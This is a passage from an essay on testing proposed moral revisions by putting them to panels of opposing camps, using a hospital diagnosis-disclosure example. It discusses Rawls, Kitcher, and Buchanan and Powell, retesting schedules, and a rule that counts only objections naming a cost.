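In his account of legitimacy, Rawls counts only reasonable outlooks, roughly those of people who will offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do. Critics call this circular, because if being reasonable includes accepting liberal principles, all reasonable people will agree on them. The organiser would make the same mistake if he dropped the shielding camp on the ground that any reasonable person would want doctors to ask the patient.

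The organiser can avoid the crudest form of circularity by setting a condition before the vote that does not mention the revision. For example, a camp might have a veto only if its members would accept the same treatment when they were dying. Most families who hide a diagnosis from dying relatives would probably meet this condition. A man who wants doctors to tell him about his wife's illness, but not to tell her about his, would fail it. But he may sincerely believe that husbands and wives have different duties, and he can fairly object that the condition assumes they don't. Any such condition makes some moral assumption, so the organiser should publish the condition and report the result with and without the excluded camp.

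Kitcher's ideal conversation includes everyone the decision affects, so the slave owner takes part alongside the slave. But the owner's actual vote has no special authority, since he might vote differently if he sympathised with the person he owned. An organiser can give judges more information and let them hear from patients whose families kept the truth from them, but he can't create mutual sympathy. If he guesses how a more sympathetic camp would have voted, he is replacing the camp's actual vote with his own judgement.

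Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell count a better understanding of who has moral standing among the main types of moral progress. Their leading examples are the extension of human rights to all human beings and of moral concern to animals. Changes like these have often gone against the consensus of their day, as the 4% approval of interracial marriage in 1958 illustrates. Those who gain standing are usually few on the panel or absent from it, and the existing members bear the burden of the change. So the test is probably least reliable for one of the most important kinds of improvement.

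Buchanan and Powell disagree with thinkers who believe that evolution has fixed the limits of human concern, which would make such failures permanent. They argue that people can extend their concern to outsiders when they have enough comfort and security and their culture supplies the right ideas. This is a reason to ask a reluctant camp again later, but by the same reasoning, a camp might withdraw its approval in harder times.

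### What to do with a failed revision

The simplest way to handle false rejections is to treat a pass as support and a failure as no verdict. Community Notes does something similar by leaving most notes undecided. Given the figures at the start of this section, this policy is justified when the camps split, since a split barely changes the odds that a revision is good, but not when both camps reject the revision, because the chance that it is good then drops from 25% to 7%. The organiser should record splits and joint rejections separately, and drop a revision that both camps have clearly rejected unless someone finds a shared interest behind the vote.

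When the test gives no verdict, the hospital still has to act, and the doctor goes on deciding even though the right-to-know camp has never accepted that policy. A model can make this less one-sided by telling staff that people disagree and setting out what each camp would advise. But that is also a change from "leave it to the doctor", so it must pass the test too. It may pass more easily, since each camp would at least hear its view stated.

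A revision that only one camp supported can go to a later panel. The organiser should set that panel's date as soon as the revision fails, because otherwise he can wait for a favourable moment. If he had retested same-sex marriage every year and stopped at the first success, he would have adopted it in 2021 without learning that Republican support would soon fall. Requiring a second pass a year later would not have helped, since it also passed in 2022, but a second vote three years after the first would have failed. Marriage between Black and white people would have passed both votes, because white approval never fell below 60% in Gallup's surveys after 1997.

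Waiting for the camps to agree is slow compared with a revision loop, which may finish in weeks. By the time a panel approves a revision, a successor may have replaced the model that wrote it, so the organiser has to keep the text, the votes and the reasons. A rejected revision also won't necessarily gain support with time. Between 2021 and 2026, for example, the share of Americans who consider changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 46% to 38%, with declines among Republicans, independents and Democrats.

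The most drastic reply is to count a camp's objection only when it names a cost. Judges who vote against "ask the patient first" would have to write down who would be worse off and how. "The question itself frightens her" would count, while "this is not how we do things" would not. The rule would keep mere habit from blocking a change, but its effect depends on which objections it removes. The first row below gives the original figures, and the other two show what happens if the rule discounts some of camp B's rejections:

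| Share of camp B's objections that the rule discounts | Good revisions that pass | Chance that a passing revision is good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 73% |
| Half, whether the revision is good or bad | 60% | 42% |
| 60% if the revision is good, 10% if it is bad | 64% | 69% |

Counting only objections that name a cost would let many more improvements pass, and passing would remain nearly as good a sign that a revision is good, if people object to good revisions mostly out of habit and to bad ones mostly because of real costs. But the rule would make the test useless if naming a cost only shows that a judge is articulate. Psychologists have found that people often look for arguments to defend what they already believe, so many judges could probably name a cost when asked. In 1958, someone who objected to a marriage between a Black woman and a white man might have said that the neighbours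 would shun the couple's children. That cost was real, but it came from the disapproval itself, and an organiser who refuses to count such costs is judging the objection on its merits. The rule would also exclude people who object because of a religious duty and claim no harm to anyone, and they would hardly regard the policy as one they had accepted.

An organiser can use the objections without taking away anyone's vote. If most objectors in the shielding camp write that the question frightens patients, the model can draft a version that addresses this, such as having the hospital ask everyone on admission, before any diagnosis, how much they would want to know and whom else the doctor should tell. A new panel can then compare that version with "leave it to the doctor", as long as the organiser counts this as another attempt at the same change.
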